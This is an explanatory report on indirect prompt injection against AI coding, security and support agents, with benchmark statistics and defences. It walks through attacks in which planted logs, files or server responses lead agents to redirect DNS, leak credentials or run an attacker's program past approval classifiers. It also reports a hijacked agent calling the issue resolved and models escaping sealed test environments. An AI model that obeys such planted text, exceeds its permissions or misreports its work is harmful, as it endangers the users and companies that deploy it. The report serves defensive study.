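3. A user asked the coding agent Cursor to review the log and fix any errors.
4. Cursor read the false report with one tool and used another to "correct" the DNS records, which determine where a company's web and email traffic goes.

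The traffic could now go to the attacker's domain. According to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, the agent then reported the issue as resolved. The agent made only tool calls that the company had allowed.

Tenet's attack also worked nine times out of ten against Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, the model that never requested a planted command in Shah's test. The results are compatible because Shah used the same fixed set of texts for all eight models and counted only exact copies of the planted commands. Tenet could keep rewriting its text until one version worked. In a related test, Tenet had one AI session attack another and use each refusal to find wording the target would accept.

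The other Ghostjacking attacks used Datadog and Sentry, services that collect error reports from software. Websites often include a key in their public pages so that visitors' browsers can submit these reports. Anyone with a key can file a false report, and Tenet found more than 2,700 such keys for Datadog and nearly 2,400 for Sentry. In the Datadog attack, Claude Code followed a false report and sent out cloud credentials. In the Sentry attack, Sentry's own AI agent, Seer, adopted the attacker's fix as its own conclusion, and Cursor then ran it. Both attacks ran the attacker's program on a developer's machine. Agents whose job is to read untrusted code face the same danger.

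The platforms have limited options. After Tenet reported an earlier version of the Sentry attack in June, Sentry blocked the specific text from the demonstration, according to Hackread's *Agentjacking*. Attackers could get past that block by rewording the text. Cloudflare could remove or shorten user agents in its logs, but investigators need accurate records of what attackers sent.

The company that connects the agent has more control. In *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026), advisers to the security research firm IANS recommend that agents which read logs be unable to change anything and that a person approve every DNS change. Cloudflare (2026) describes a similar division in its own security service, where fixed procedures collect the evidence, AI agents analyse it and human analysts receive recommendations. An agent restricted in this way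 could not have moved the domain, though it could still have given an analyst bad advice.

### Are half of the Fortune 500 exposed?

Coker (2026), in *"Ghostjacking" Exploits AI Agents' Trusted Access to Evade Firewall*, reports Tenet's claim that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. The supporting figures are the shares of these companies that use Cloudflare (42%) and Datadog (48%).

The domain attack can succeed only if a company uses Cloudflare and has connected an agent that can both read the firewall's log and change DNS records. Someone must also ask that agent to review the log. The Datadog attack requires an exposed key and an agent that reads the error reports and can run commands.

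Tenet has more direct evidence for far fewer organisations. SC Media reports that Tenet identified at least 48 with a potentially susceptible Cloudflare setup and confirmed that six of them were in the Fortune 500. Six companies are 1.2% of that list, whereas half would be 250. Forkast attributes another estimate to the same talk, of more than 15,000 organisations, including 27% of the Fortune 1000. The gap suggests that some of the figures cover possible targets and others cover setups that Tenet actually found.

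The true share could be well above 1.2%, since outsiders can't see most companies' internal agents, and a company might be open to the Datadog or Sentry attack instead. But a count of customers isn't enough to show that half are vulnerable. PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* also notes that every reported attack was a controlled test, so there is no evidence of actual victims.

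## Can agents that test code and networks be made to run an attacker's commands?

An agent that tests software or probes a network has a command line, and its job includes running unfamiliar code. It runs a project's tests, installs the packages the project needs and tries out the tools that come with it. If planted text leads the agent to classify a malicious file as harmless, it may run the file. By contrast, a false verdict from an agent that only summarises logs does no harm until a person or another program acts on it.

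Security specialists call the result remote code execution, which means an outsider can run commands of their choice on someone else's computer. Coding agents run command-line tools with the same permissions as their user, according to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*. On a developer's laptop, those permissions often cover the company's source code, saved passwords and the keys to its cloud servers.

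### Friendly Fire

In July 2026, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large AI companies, published a demonstration called Friendly Fire. The institute's *Exploit Brief* describes how two popular coding agents ran an attacker's program while checking a code library for security problems. Both vendors advertise their agents for this kind of check.

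The researchers took a copy of geopy, an open-source library for looking up map coordinates, and added a few files, including a hostile program disguised as part of an ordinary code checker. The library's documentation now recommended the checker as a routine step. The researchers then asked each agent, in one plain sentence, to test the security of the library. The agent read the documentation, inspected the planted files, judged them safe and ran the program without asking anyone.

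| Agent | Versions tested | Models | Permission setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code | 2.1.116, 2.1.196, 2.1.198, 2.1.199 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 | Auto mode |
| OpenAI's Codex | 0.142.4 | GPT-5.5 | Auto-review |

Under both settings, a classifier decides which actions can go ahead without a person's approval, as a compromise between asking about every command and never asking. The settings were off by default at the time (The Hacker News, 2026), and the attack worked only if users had switched them on.

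Milanov and Khlaaf wrote the planted files for Sonnet 4.6, but they also worked unchanged on the other three models. In some runs Sonnet 5 noticed that the files did not belong to the original geopy, and Opus 4.8 noticed that the program did not match its supposed source code, but both ran the program anyway. Shah found that with cloud logs, too, models that recognised an attack still sometimes requested dangerous commands.

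The researchers demonstrated the attack on real products and repeated it "numerous times, with success", but they do not say how many attempts they made or how many failed, so the success rate is unknown. They stopped once the hostile program had run on the machine, and did not try to gain wider privileges there or spread to other computers. Nobody has reported criminals using the method.

An attacker would first have to get the files into a library that people use, which is realistic. Thieves have already slipped malicious code into published software, including the PyTorch Lightning library in April 2026. A maintainer can also turn hostile, as jqwik's did by planting an instruction for AI agents to delete the testing tool's tests and code. Claude Code caught that crude attempt, but some other agents did not. A company that fears poisoned updates might have an agent check each one automatically,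 and that check would start the attacker's program.

### The vendors' replies

Milanov and Khlaaf told both companies about the attack, although the companies' security disclosure policies didn't cover it. Neither company answered a request for comment before publication, according to ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity*.

On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on the individual and team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) defends the change partly with a test by an outside company, Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 indirect injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in auto-review. Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, so the result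 is weak evidence of how auto mode would hold up against attacks developed specifically for it.

Within two weeks, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude Code, using Opus 5 in auto mode, to run his code. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that he asked it to summarise a web page. Claude refused to run a program that the site supplied and wrote its own instead, but Claude's program then loaded another of Rehberger's files. He tested three variants five times each and succeeded in 60–80% of attempts. The percentages are rough because he made so few attempts, but they show that a score of 0 in 720 did not mean safety.

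Willison (2026) notes in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that in a few of the runs Rehberger reported, Claude noticed the malicious process and tried to stop it, but the classifier blocked the command.

Anthropic told Rehberger that auto mode was working as designed. In his paraphrase, the company called it "a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". Anthropic also concedes in its announcement that auto mode does not eliminate risk, and it advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

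### The case against haste in critical infrastructure

Milanov and Khlaaf want governments to slow down on AI for cyber defence, which an executive order of 2 June 2026 promotes in the United States. Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir all have programmes or standards that encourage it. They argue that an agent cannot review outside code without reading strangers' text, and cannot do much with that code unless it can run commands. Friendly Fire needed only those two abilities. They also argue that better training will not remove the weakness, because models do not reliably separate data from instructions. Requiring people to approve every command would defeat the purpose of automation, and tired reviewers miss things.

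They therefore advise against letting any agent read untrusted data if it can run arbitrary code or reach security-critical systems, or if its output informs security-critical decisions. In a summary for policymakers, the AI Now Institute goes further and advises organisations not to use agents at all in cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure.

The demonstration strongly supports the advice about running code but gives less support to the advice about output. Following the latter would rule out almost every agent in a security operations centre, including those that cannot run anything. Friendly Fire did not test such agents, but the experiments with planted log entries give some reason to distrust their verdicts.

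Milanov and Khlaaf also assume that AI defenders are not urgently needed, because they regard the benefit of AI to attackers as unproven. That assumption is hard to maintain after Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had hacked three outside organisations during testing (Chan, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). If attackers can use models this capable, defending without AI is also risky, and the choice depends on whether deployers can make the defending agents safe enough.

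### A server that attacks its tester

Friendly Fire used files already on the defender's machine. An agent that probes a network faces a more active opponent, because whoever controls the server it is testing can choose what to send back.

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tested this on the Cybersecurity AI framework (CAI), a tool for building agents that find and exploit security flaws. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which makes CAI, and Rynning, of Oracle, had first reported the weakness to the project. Their worked example has four stages:

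1. The agent sends the server a routine query and receives an ordinary answer.
2. It requests the full page, which contains a command in encoded form and text that presents the command as a security flaw.
3. The agent has instructions to exploit any flaw it finds, so it decodes the command as evidence.
4. It prepares to run the command, which would give the server's owner control of the tester's machine.

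The researchers intercepted the final command. The whole sequence took less than 20 seconds.

CAI had marked the page as data from a tool, but this did not help. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning believe the mark made the text look more trustworthy, though they did not test that separately. The mark's failure fits Ye and colleagues' finding that labels affect a model less than writing style does.

The main test covered 14 variants of the attack, each tried ten times. Of the 140 attempts, 128 (91.4%) succeeded. Direct instructions to run a command worked in all 20 attempts, while instructions hidden in comments or documentation worked in 7 out of 10. The paper also gives a success rate of 100%, which means only that every variant worked at least once.

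The researchers then added a defence with four layers:

- A container, which separates the agent's commands from the rest of the computer.
- A filter that searches fetched pages for signs of injection and labels outside content as data.
- A block on writing scripts that decode and run hidden commands.
- Further checks on the agent's input and output, using both fixed patterns and an AI model.

With the defence on, none of the 140 attempts succeeded. The checks added about 12 milliseconds of delay and wrongly blocked fewer than 0.1% of harmless cases.

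Those results show that a deployer can stop known attacks cheaply. They are much weaker evidence about new attacks, because some of the filters searched for the same phrases and encodings that the test attacks used, and nobody rewrote the attacks to get around the filters. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning call the protection fragile and expect each new model capability to create ways around it. They did not measure the four layers separately, so a deployer who can afford only two cannot tell which to keep.

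In January 2026, five months after the study, the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-25130 Detail* recorded another way to run an attacker's commands through CAI. The framework let its agents use a file-search command without human approval because the developers considered it safe. An attacker who could influence the details of the search could make the command run other commands. The developers have since fixed the flaw, but the assumption that such a command is safe to run without approval is common.

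### Why approved commands are a weak boundary

Many agents come with a list of commands they may run without asking. The lists usually contain everyday programs that search files, display text or show a project's history, and leave out programs that can obviously do damage.

A command consists of a program's name and its arguments, which tell the program what to work on and how. A deployer may approve a file-search program so that the agent can list the Python files in a folder. The program may also have an option that starts a second program for every file it finds. If the agent's software checks only the name, a stranger whose text influences the arguments can use that option to start a program that nobody approved, an attack called argument injection.

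The security company Trail of Bits used it to get past human approval in three popular agents, which it did not name because the vendors were still dealing with the flaws. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents*, from October 2025, describes three different designs:

| How the agent limited commands | Why the limit failed |
|---|---|
| A broad list of approved programs, including one that runs a project's tests | The test program had an option to start any other program |
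| A short list, with filters for options known to be dangerous | Two approved programs had options the filters missed. One wrote a file and the other ran it |
| No free choice of commands. Each tool built its own command from the agent's input | The tool treated a search term that looked like an option as a real option |

These were demonstrations on real products, and each needed only one prompt. Trail of Bits typed the prompts directly, but reports that the same text also works when an attacker plants it in code comments, repositories or logs.

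The flaw in the third design is straightforward to fix. Many command-line programs accept a marker that tells them to treat everything after it as plain data, and developers who build each command themselves can insert it every time. Lists of approved programs are harder to secure because common utilities have hundreds of options between them, and blocking all options would make the programs useless. Trail of Bits considers such lists "fundamentally flawed" without isolation.

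Even a perfect check on arguments would not have stopped Friendly Fire if the deployer had approved running the project's own scripts. A test command runs whatever the project's authors put in the tests, and installing a package can run its authors' code. NVIDIA notes that once an approved program starts another one, the agent's software can no longer monitor or control what happens.

Users often broaden the lists further. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 5% of active command-line users of Claude Code let it run any command, and another 43% had approved programs such as Python, which allows nearly as much. Auto mode ignores these broad rules and sends the commands to its classifier.

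Banning individual commands works no better. In April 2026 Aonan Guan and two researchers from Johns Hopkins University demonstrated an attack on Claude Code Security Review, an agent that checks proposed code changes on the software-hosting site GitHub. Text planted in the title of a proposed change made the agent run commands, collect credentials and publish them as a security finding. Anthropic rated the flaw critical, but its fix removed one command and did not restrict the agent to what a review needs, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. Guan thinks a reworded attack would still work, although he did not try to bypass the fix completely.

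### What isolation has to cover

Some critics accept the findings of Friendly Fire but not AI Now's conclusion. Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, blames a setup in which one process can read untrusted data, run commands and reach sensitive systems, with only a classifier as protection. Separating those powers would let companies keep using the agents. Willison and Rehberger likewise recommend running agents in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what programs inside it can reach. Trail of Bits calls sandboxing the most effective defence available.

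The reply is persuasive because a sandbox does not depend on the model's judgement. Suppose a company gives its agent a temporary virtual machine containing a copy of the poisoned geopy, with no passwords and no internet connection. The agent may still run the attacker's program, but the program can reach only a copy of a public library, and the company deletes the machine an hour later.

NVIDIA's minimum requirement for files is that the sandbox stop the agent from writing anything outside its working folder. Computers run some settings files automatically, so an attacker who changes one can get code to run later, outside the sandbox. The sandbox must also stop the agent from changing its own configuration files, even those inside the folder. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* reports that researchers at the Black Hat conference in August 2026 showed that planted text could persist in an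 instruction file that OpenAI's Codex could edit. NVIDIA also recommends blocking the agent from reading files outside the folder, since they can reveal secrets and help an attacker plan the next step.

Credentials need separate protection because network controls don't always stop an agent from leaking them. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes tests in which these controls stopped the company's own attack team from sending passwords out directly, but the team persuaded the agents to reveal them in the chat. NVIDIA therefore advises keeping long-lasting secrets out of both the agent's context and the environment where it runs commands. If a task needs access to another system, the deployer can supply a credential that covers only that task and expires soon afterwards.

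NVIDIA recommends blocking every outbound network connection except those on a short approved list, and allowing DNS lookups only through trusted servers. This stops most malicious programs from contacting their owners. It cannot fully protect an agent that tests other people's servers, because the agent has to contact the server that may be attacking it. In one of Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning's attacks, the agent sent its stored settings, including an access key, to the server it was testing. A firewall would have had to allow that connection, so the protection has to come from not giving the agent valuable keys.

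Milanov and Khlaaf object that sandboxes have flaws too. Claude Code's sandbox had at least two publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in 2026, and a hostile program already running inside can search for others. Many sandboxes also share the computer's kernel, the core of its operating system, so a flaw there can give an attacker control of the whole machine. NVIDIA recommends a virtual machine with its own kernel for this reason. Sandboxes also fail when they are poorly configured. Anthropic found the three hacks by its models while looking for tests in which a model had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. No outsider had manipulated those models.

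These objections show that isolation can fail, but it is still useful. Friendly Fire did not attempt an escape, and an attacker would need a second flaw to achieve one. Developers can usually fix a sandbox flaw once they know of it, whereas nobody has a complete fix for prompt injection. For most companies, isolating the agent is a large improvement over running it on a developer's laptop, though Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as "safe but high-maintenance". At a power station, the agent should run on a machine with no connection to the control systems, so that even a successful escape does not reach them.

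Isolation does not make the agent's findings reliable. NVIDIA excludes misleading output from its sandboxing guidance and leaves users to check for it. An agent in a perfect sandbox could still report that a poisoned library is safe, and a company that trusted the report might install the library on its live servers, where the sandbox offers no protection.

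## How often do these attacks succeed, in tests and in the field?

In tests published in 2026, attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time against some models and more than 90% of the time against others. Nobody has a comparable figure for real attacks, because most failed attempts leave no public record. The success rate in a test can also depend as much on how researchers ran the test as on the model.

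### What counts as a success

An attack success rate depends partly on how strictly researchers define success. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as successful only if it fully achieves its goal. In one of its tests, the attacker wants a support agent to grant at least $300 of store credit, although the shop's limit is $100. If the agent granted $250, the attack would count as a failure, even though the agent had exceeded the limit by $150.

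The measured success rate also depends on how success is judged. Chen and colleagues use software that inspects the simulated systems afterwards, for example to check whether the credit is on the account. Other researchers have a language model read the transcript, which is less reliable because an agent can announce a refund it never issued. Criteria that are too narrow can also miss successful attacks. In Shah's tests with cloud logs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have looked immune if Shah had counted only exact copies of the planted command.

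Success also depends on the attacker's knowledge. Chen and colleagues had an attacking program revise each attack up to ten times against an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.1. They kept attacks that worked and replayed them unchanged against other models. An attacker who rewrote the attacks for each model would probably succeed more often than the researchers did, while one who sent a first draft would probably succeed less often, because the researchers had already discarded the failures.

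### One try or two hundred

If every try has the same chance *p* of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

The term (1 − *p*)^*k* is the chance that all *k* tries fail. With *p* = 1% and *k* = 100, the formula gives the 63% from the earlier example. If the developer makes the model ten times as robust, cutting *p* to 0.1%, the attacker needs 1,000 tries for the same 63% chance of success.

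Repeated attacks on the same agent are not independent of one another, as Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6 show. VentureBeat reports that a single attack on an agent using a graphical interface, with extended thinking on and no added safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the chance that at least one had succeeded was 78.6%. If the attempts had been independent, it would have passed that level by the eighth.

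The likely explanation is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an attack works four times out of five in two scenarios and never in eight others. Across all ten, the first try succeeds 16% of the time, but even a thousand tries per scenario cannot raise the success rate above 20%. But an attacker who uses each refusal to improve the next message, as Tenet did before its Ghostjacking demonstrations, may succeed sooner than the formula predicts.

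The true success rate can be above zero even when every attack in a test fails. Anthropic cited 720 failed attacks in defence of auto mode. If those attacks were independent, a standard rule of thumb (three divided by the number of tries) would put the true rate below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. But the testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each. If repeats of a scenario nearly always end the same way, the test is closer to 72 independent tries, and the limit rises to about 4%. Neither limit applies to kinds of attack the testers did not try, such as Rehberger's.

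### A simulated support desk

DTap, which Chen and colleagues released in May 2026, simulates more than 50 common workplace systems. It includes a support desk for an online shop, where the agent can look up customers, issue refunds and store credit, change orders and send emails.

The researchers wrote 160 ordinary tasks across six workflows: enquiries, order changes, returns and refunds, compensation, subscriptions, and account changes. Their attacks cover six kinds of harm: disclosing another customer's personal data, committing financial fraud, taking destructive actions in bulk, interfering with another customer's orders, sending abusive emails, and misstating company policy.

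In a direct attack, the customer in the chat is the attacker, who may also have planted text elsewhere. In an indirect attack, an honest customer makes a normal request, and the attack comes from text that a third party has planted. The table shows results for eight combinations of a model and an agent framework, the software that connects the model to its tools.

| Framework | Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Direct attacks that succeeded | Indirect attacks that succeeded |
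|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.4 | 89.7% | 64.7% | 54.7% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.2 | 91.3% | 70.2% | 53.9% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-OSS-120B | 77.1% | 31.2% | 21.4% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.4% | 1.3% | 2.9% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.7% | 27.6% | 23.4% |
| Google ADK | Gemini 3 Pro | 91.3% | 40.3% | 75.1% |
| OpenClaw | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.9% | 17.9% | 5.7% |
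| OpenClaw | GPT-5.2 | 89.1% | 61.4% | 51.7% |

Opus 4.6 was the hardest model to manipulate and completed about as many ordinary tasks as any other, so its resistance did not make it less useful. GPT-OSS-120B's fairly low attack success rates are less reassuring, because it rarely refused a direct attack but often lacked the skill to carry it out.

Gemini 3 Pro resisted direct attacks much better than indirect ones. It often refused hostile messages from customers before using any tool, which Chen and colleagues attribute to a filter on users' prompts. In indirect attacks, the customer's request was innocent, so the filter had nothing to block. Gemini disclosed personal data in every indirect attack designed to obtain it.

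Each headline rate is an unweighted average of the rates for the six kinds of harm, regardless of how many attacks each kind contains. GPT-5.4 interfered with another customer's orders in 100% of indirect attacks, but the results for that harm are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests there were only six attacks.

Many of the attacks also relied on altered tool descriptions, which an ordinary customer cannot edit. Indirect attacks succeeded on average 24.1% of the time when they only planted text in records or messages, 33.3% when they only altered tool descriptions, and 42.2% when they did both. The 24.1% figure is more relevant to a shop worried about its customers and not its software suppliers. Direct attacks succeeded 30.6% of the time when they used only the customer's message, and 62.5% when they also used planted text.

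### Refunds are the hardest request to judge

Chen and colleagues also gave the agents each malicious goal without disguising it, and the agents refused nearly all of them. The only exception was financial fraud, where GPT-5.4 complied 25% of the time and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each complied 10% of the time. An improper refund is harder to recognise than a request to cancel 50 strangers' orders, because it uses the same tool as a proper refund and the agent can tell the two apart only by checking the details against the shop's policy.

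Once the attackers disguised their requests, direct attempts at financial fraud succeeded 95% of the time against both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2. Indirect attempts succeeded less than 18% of the time.

One indirect attack that did succeed closely resembles the kettle example. A customer whose order was late asked for a small credit. The attacker had planted a false manager's approval in a case note and a matching one in the order's details. Gemini 3 Pro found both, granted $325 and cited the approval in its reply, although it could have looked up the $100 limit. Opus 4.6 refused. The test made the attack easier, since the case note appeared under a back-office name that a customer could not normally use.

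DTap also lets agents issue refunds and credits without human approval. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that companies today usually require approval for high-impact actions, but chose full autonomy to measure the worst plausible case. The rates therefore show how often the agent tried to do the wrong thing and nothing stopped it. A shop that reviews every credit above $100 might have caught the false approval.

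### Leaks from a customer database

Another part of DTap tests agents that work in a CRM. Indirect attacks aimed at sending customer data to outsiders succeeded 92.5% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, 67.5% against GPT-5.4 and 50% against Sonnet 4.5. None succeeded against Opus 4.6. These attacks resemble the demonstrations on Agentforce and Copilot Studio, though here too some attacks altered tools or the agent's stored instructions as well as records.

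An agent can also leak data to someone who simply asks. Salesforce researchers tested this in *CRMArena-Pro* (2025), a simulated CRM with invented customers. They asked agents for confidential information that the user was not entitled to see, and the agents almost never refused. The agents refused more often when their instructions included a confidentiality rule, but they then completed fewer legitimate tasks.

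The two results are compatible because the requests in DTap's plain-language test described an obviously harmful goal, while those in CRMArena-Pro could look like routine work. A support agent receives far more requests that look routine, so a low attack success rate on obviously harmful ones is weak evidence that it protects ordinary records well.

### What public competitions add

*AgentDojo* (2024), an influential early benchmark, mostly added malicious instructions to the end of normal tool results, a method that Chen and colleagues consider unrealistic. Competitions avoid stale attacks by letting many people invent new ones.

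Gray Swan, an AI security company, organises such competitions with partners including the UK AI Security Institute. In a 2025 competition, participants made 1.8 million attempts to make 22 agents break their deployers' rules, and more than 60,000, about one in 30, succeeded. Most of the agents broke most of the tested rules within 10 to 100 attempts, so a persistent attacker was very likely to succeed despite the low success rate per attempt.

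A later competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), set participants the harder goal of making an agent do something harmful and give its user no sign of it in the final answer. In 272,000 attempts against 13 models, participants succeeded 8,648 times, again about 3%. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These percentages probably understate how often a skilled attacker would succeed with a finished attack. A participant may send dozens of poor drafts before finding one that works, and each of those drafts counts as a failure. A criminal could test drafts on a private copy of the agent and send the victim only the version that worked.

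### Are newer models harder to manipulate?

Developers now publish injection results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on an injection benchmark run by Gray Swan. But on Anthropic's tests of coding and computer use, it scored between two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview.

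According to Digital Applied (2026), the same card gives a 0.41% success rate against coding agents for attacks that adapt to the model's responses, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8. The test allowed 200 attempts per scenario. Attacks on Opus 4.6 had a 0% success rate in a coding test four months earlier. It is more likely that Anthropic had made the test harder than that Opus 4.8 was weaker, so figures from different cards do not form a trend.

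OpenAI published figures for GPT-6 Sol on 7 October. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that the model resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. About one indirect injection in 35 therefore succeeded. The figure for direct injections covers users who try to override the deployer's instructions. It doesn't show how the model would treat a customer who lies about a parcel, because that customer isn't trying to override those instructions.

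In late 2026, PromptArmor, which sells AI security services, tested old and new models on the same benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, which helps show whether models have improved. PromptArmor took professional tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and added attacks based on ones it had found against real products. The attackers' goals included stealing data and installing ransomware.

| Developer | Earlier model | Success rate | Later model | Success rate |
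|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | 38.6% | Muse Wonder | 15.2% |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | Grok 4.7 | 33.3% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 36.2% | Qwen3.8-Max | 30.5% |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 31.4% | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% |

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest attack success rates, at 2.4% and 4.3%. The margins of error range from about 2 percentage points for Carbon to 7 for models near 50%. Alibaba's improvement and the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 could therefore be due to chance. The falls at OpenAI, Meta and xAI and the rise at Moonshot are too large to be explained by chance. The paired models also differ in size and price, so comparing them gives only a rough measure of progress.

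Attack success rates have therefore fallen for models from several leading developers, though not to zero, and they have not fallen for every developer's models. A company that chooses a model for its price or open weights may get one no more robust than the leading models of a year ago.

Failure rates can depend as much on the test as on the model. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 33.3% of PromptArmor's tests but in only 5.83% of those that Anthropic cited for auto mode. Opus 5 failed in 10% of PromptArmor's tests and in none of those Anthropic cited. Part of the difference may come from the classifiers that checked actions in the auto mode tests. The attacks also differed, and each test's sponsor had a commercial interest in the results.

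### How closely do the tests resemble the work?

DTap's support desk comes closest to real customer service, because it has refund limits, customer records and an attacker who may be the customer. It leaves out much of a company's other protection, such as fraud teams, limits on the number of messages and staff who notice something odd. It also tests models that their developers have since replaced. The newer figures from Anthropic, OpenAI and PromptArmor mostly concern agents that write code, operate a computer or do office work for a trusted user.

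The evidence for security operations centres (SOCs) is weaker. DTap's 14 areas of work include medicine, law and telecommunications, but not SOCs. The studies of planted log entries used older models, artificial logs or both. Attack success rates could also differ greatly between an analyst's agent and an office assistant, because hostile text is rare in an office inbox but routine in a SOC, where the agent is supposed to read it closely. That might make a model more suspicious or give attackers more chances, and these tests do not show which.

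### From a rate to a number of victims

A deployer can estimate the average number of successful attacks by multiplying the success rate by the number of attempts, even when the attempts are not independent. Suppose an agent has GPT-6 Sol's 2.87% failure rate for indirect injections. If it receives 20 attacks a day, about four will succeed each week, and if it receives two a week, about three will succeed each year. Lab tests can measure the success rate, but the number of attempts has to come from field data, which nobody publishes for support agents or SOCs.

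Breach filings record how many people were affected rather than how many attacks occurred. Companies usually file them when an incident exposes personal information, so a fraudulent refund or a wrongly closed alert would not normally appear in them. The Maine filing on the Instagram thefts covers thousands of people in one breach. Someone searching the filings for incidents involving AI products would find it and might wrongly attribute the thefts to prompt injection.

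Cost estimates have a similar gap. Cross cites an IBM figure of $5.89 million for the average cost of a breach caused by prompt injection. A company cannot calculate its expected yearly loss from this figure without knowing how often such breaches happen. The average may also be too high, since companies are more likely to investigate an expensive breach thoroughly enough to identify the cause.

Security companies can report only the attacks that their products detected, so a rise in the count can mean more attacks, better detectors or more customers. Successful attacks are more likely to be among those that the products missed.

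### One demonstration, one "incident"

Incident databases rely heavily on news coverage, which introduces errors. For example, the AI-generated text in the OECD monitor's entry on Capsule's demonstrations classifies them as an incident because the flaws were "exploited in practice (not just theoretical)". The flaws were exploited only in Capsule's own tests, yet the entry records economic harm to businesses.

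The entry also lists customer service as the business function affected, so a researcher counting incidents of realised harm from customer service agents would include it, although there are no known victims. The same entry covers two products from two companies, so a researcher counting entries would record one vulnerability instead of two.

Errors in the opposite direction, where a real attack is left out, are harder to find. If a criminal had used PipeLeak and the employee had noticed nothing, nobody would have written an article and the database would have no entry. Databases built from such articles are good for finding cases to read about, but their yearly totals depend partly on how much researchers publish and journalists write, so a rise in the total is weak evidence of a rise in crime.

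### Criminals building injection tools

Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported on 13 August that criminals were developing tools to attack AI agents with indirect injection. This is evidence of intent, because criminals seem to think the method is worth some effort, which a researcher's demonstration cannot establish. Malware that contains text aimed at AI analysts, like the sample Nakajima cited, is also evidence of intent.

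Criminals may develop a tool without ever using it successfully, and those who sell tools have an incentive to exaggerate. Stronger evidence would be planted text still present in a victim's records, together with a log of the agent acting on it.

Even a mediocre tool for automating attacks could increase the number that succeed, because it lets an attacker make many more attempts. Someone who writes each attack by hand might try 20 companies, while a program could submit the same text through 20,000 public forms in a night. At a success rate of 0.1%, about 20 agents would follow the instructions. Developers have concentrated on lowering the success rate, but an attacker with such a tool can offset a tenfold reduction by sending ten times as many attacks.

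## Which deployment conditions make compromise more likely?

An attack on an agent causes a loss only if the attacker's text reaches the agent, the model complies with it, the agent's permissions allow the act, and the act does damage before anyone stops or reverses it. A deployment condition raises the risk if it makes any of these more likely.

### Four probabilities

Multiplying the chances of the four steps gives the chance that one attempt causes a loss:

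P(loss) = P(reach) × P(comply | reach) × P(allowed | comply) × P(damage | allowed)

The vertical bar means "given that", and each term assumes that all the earlier steps have already happened.

Suppose an attacker uses a web form to send a retailer's support agent a false claim for store credit. In this invented example, there is a 0.9 chance that the agent reads the form and a 0.05 chance that the model then follows its instructions. There is a 0.8 chance that the credit is within the agent's limit, and a 0.5 chance that the attacker spends it before staff can cancel it. The chance of a loss is 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.018, or 18 losses in 1,000 attempts. Repeating the calculation with different probabilities shows how much each change to the deployment would affect losses.

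If the retailer switches to a model that complies half as often, the chance falls to 0.009, or 9 losses in 1,000 attempts. If the retailer instead removes the agent's permission to issue credit, the third term becomes zero, so the retailer cannot lose money this way even if the model complies every time.

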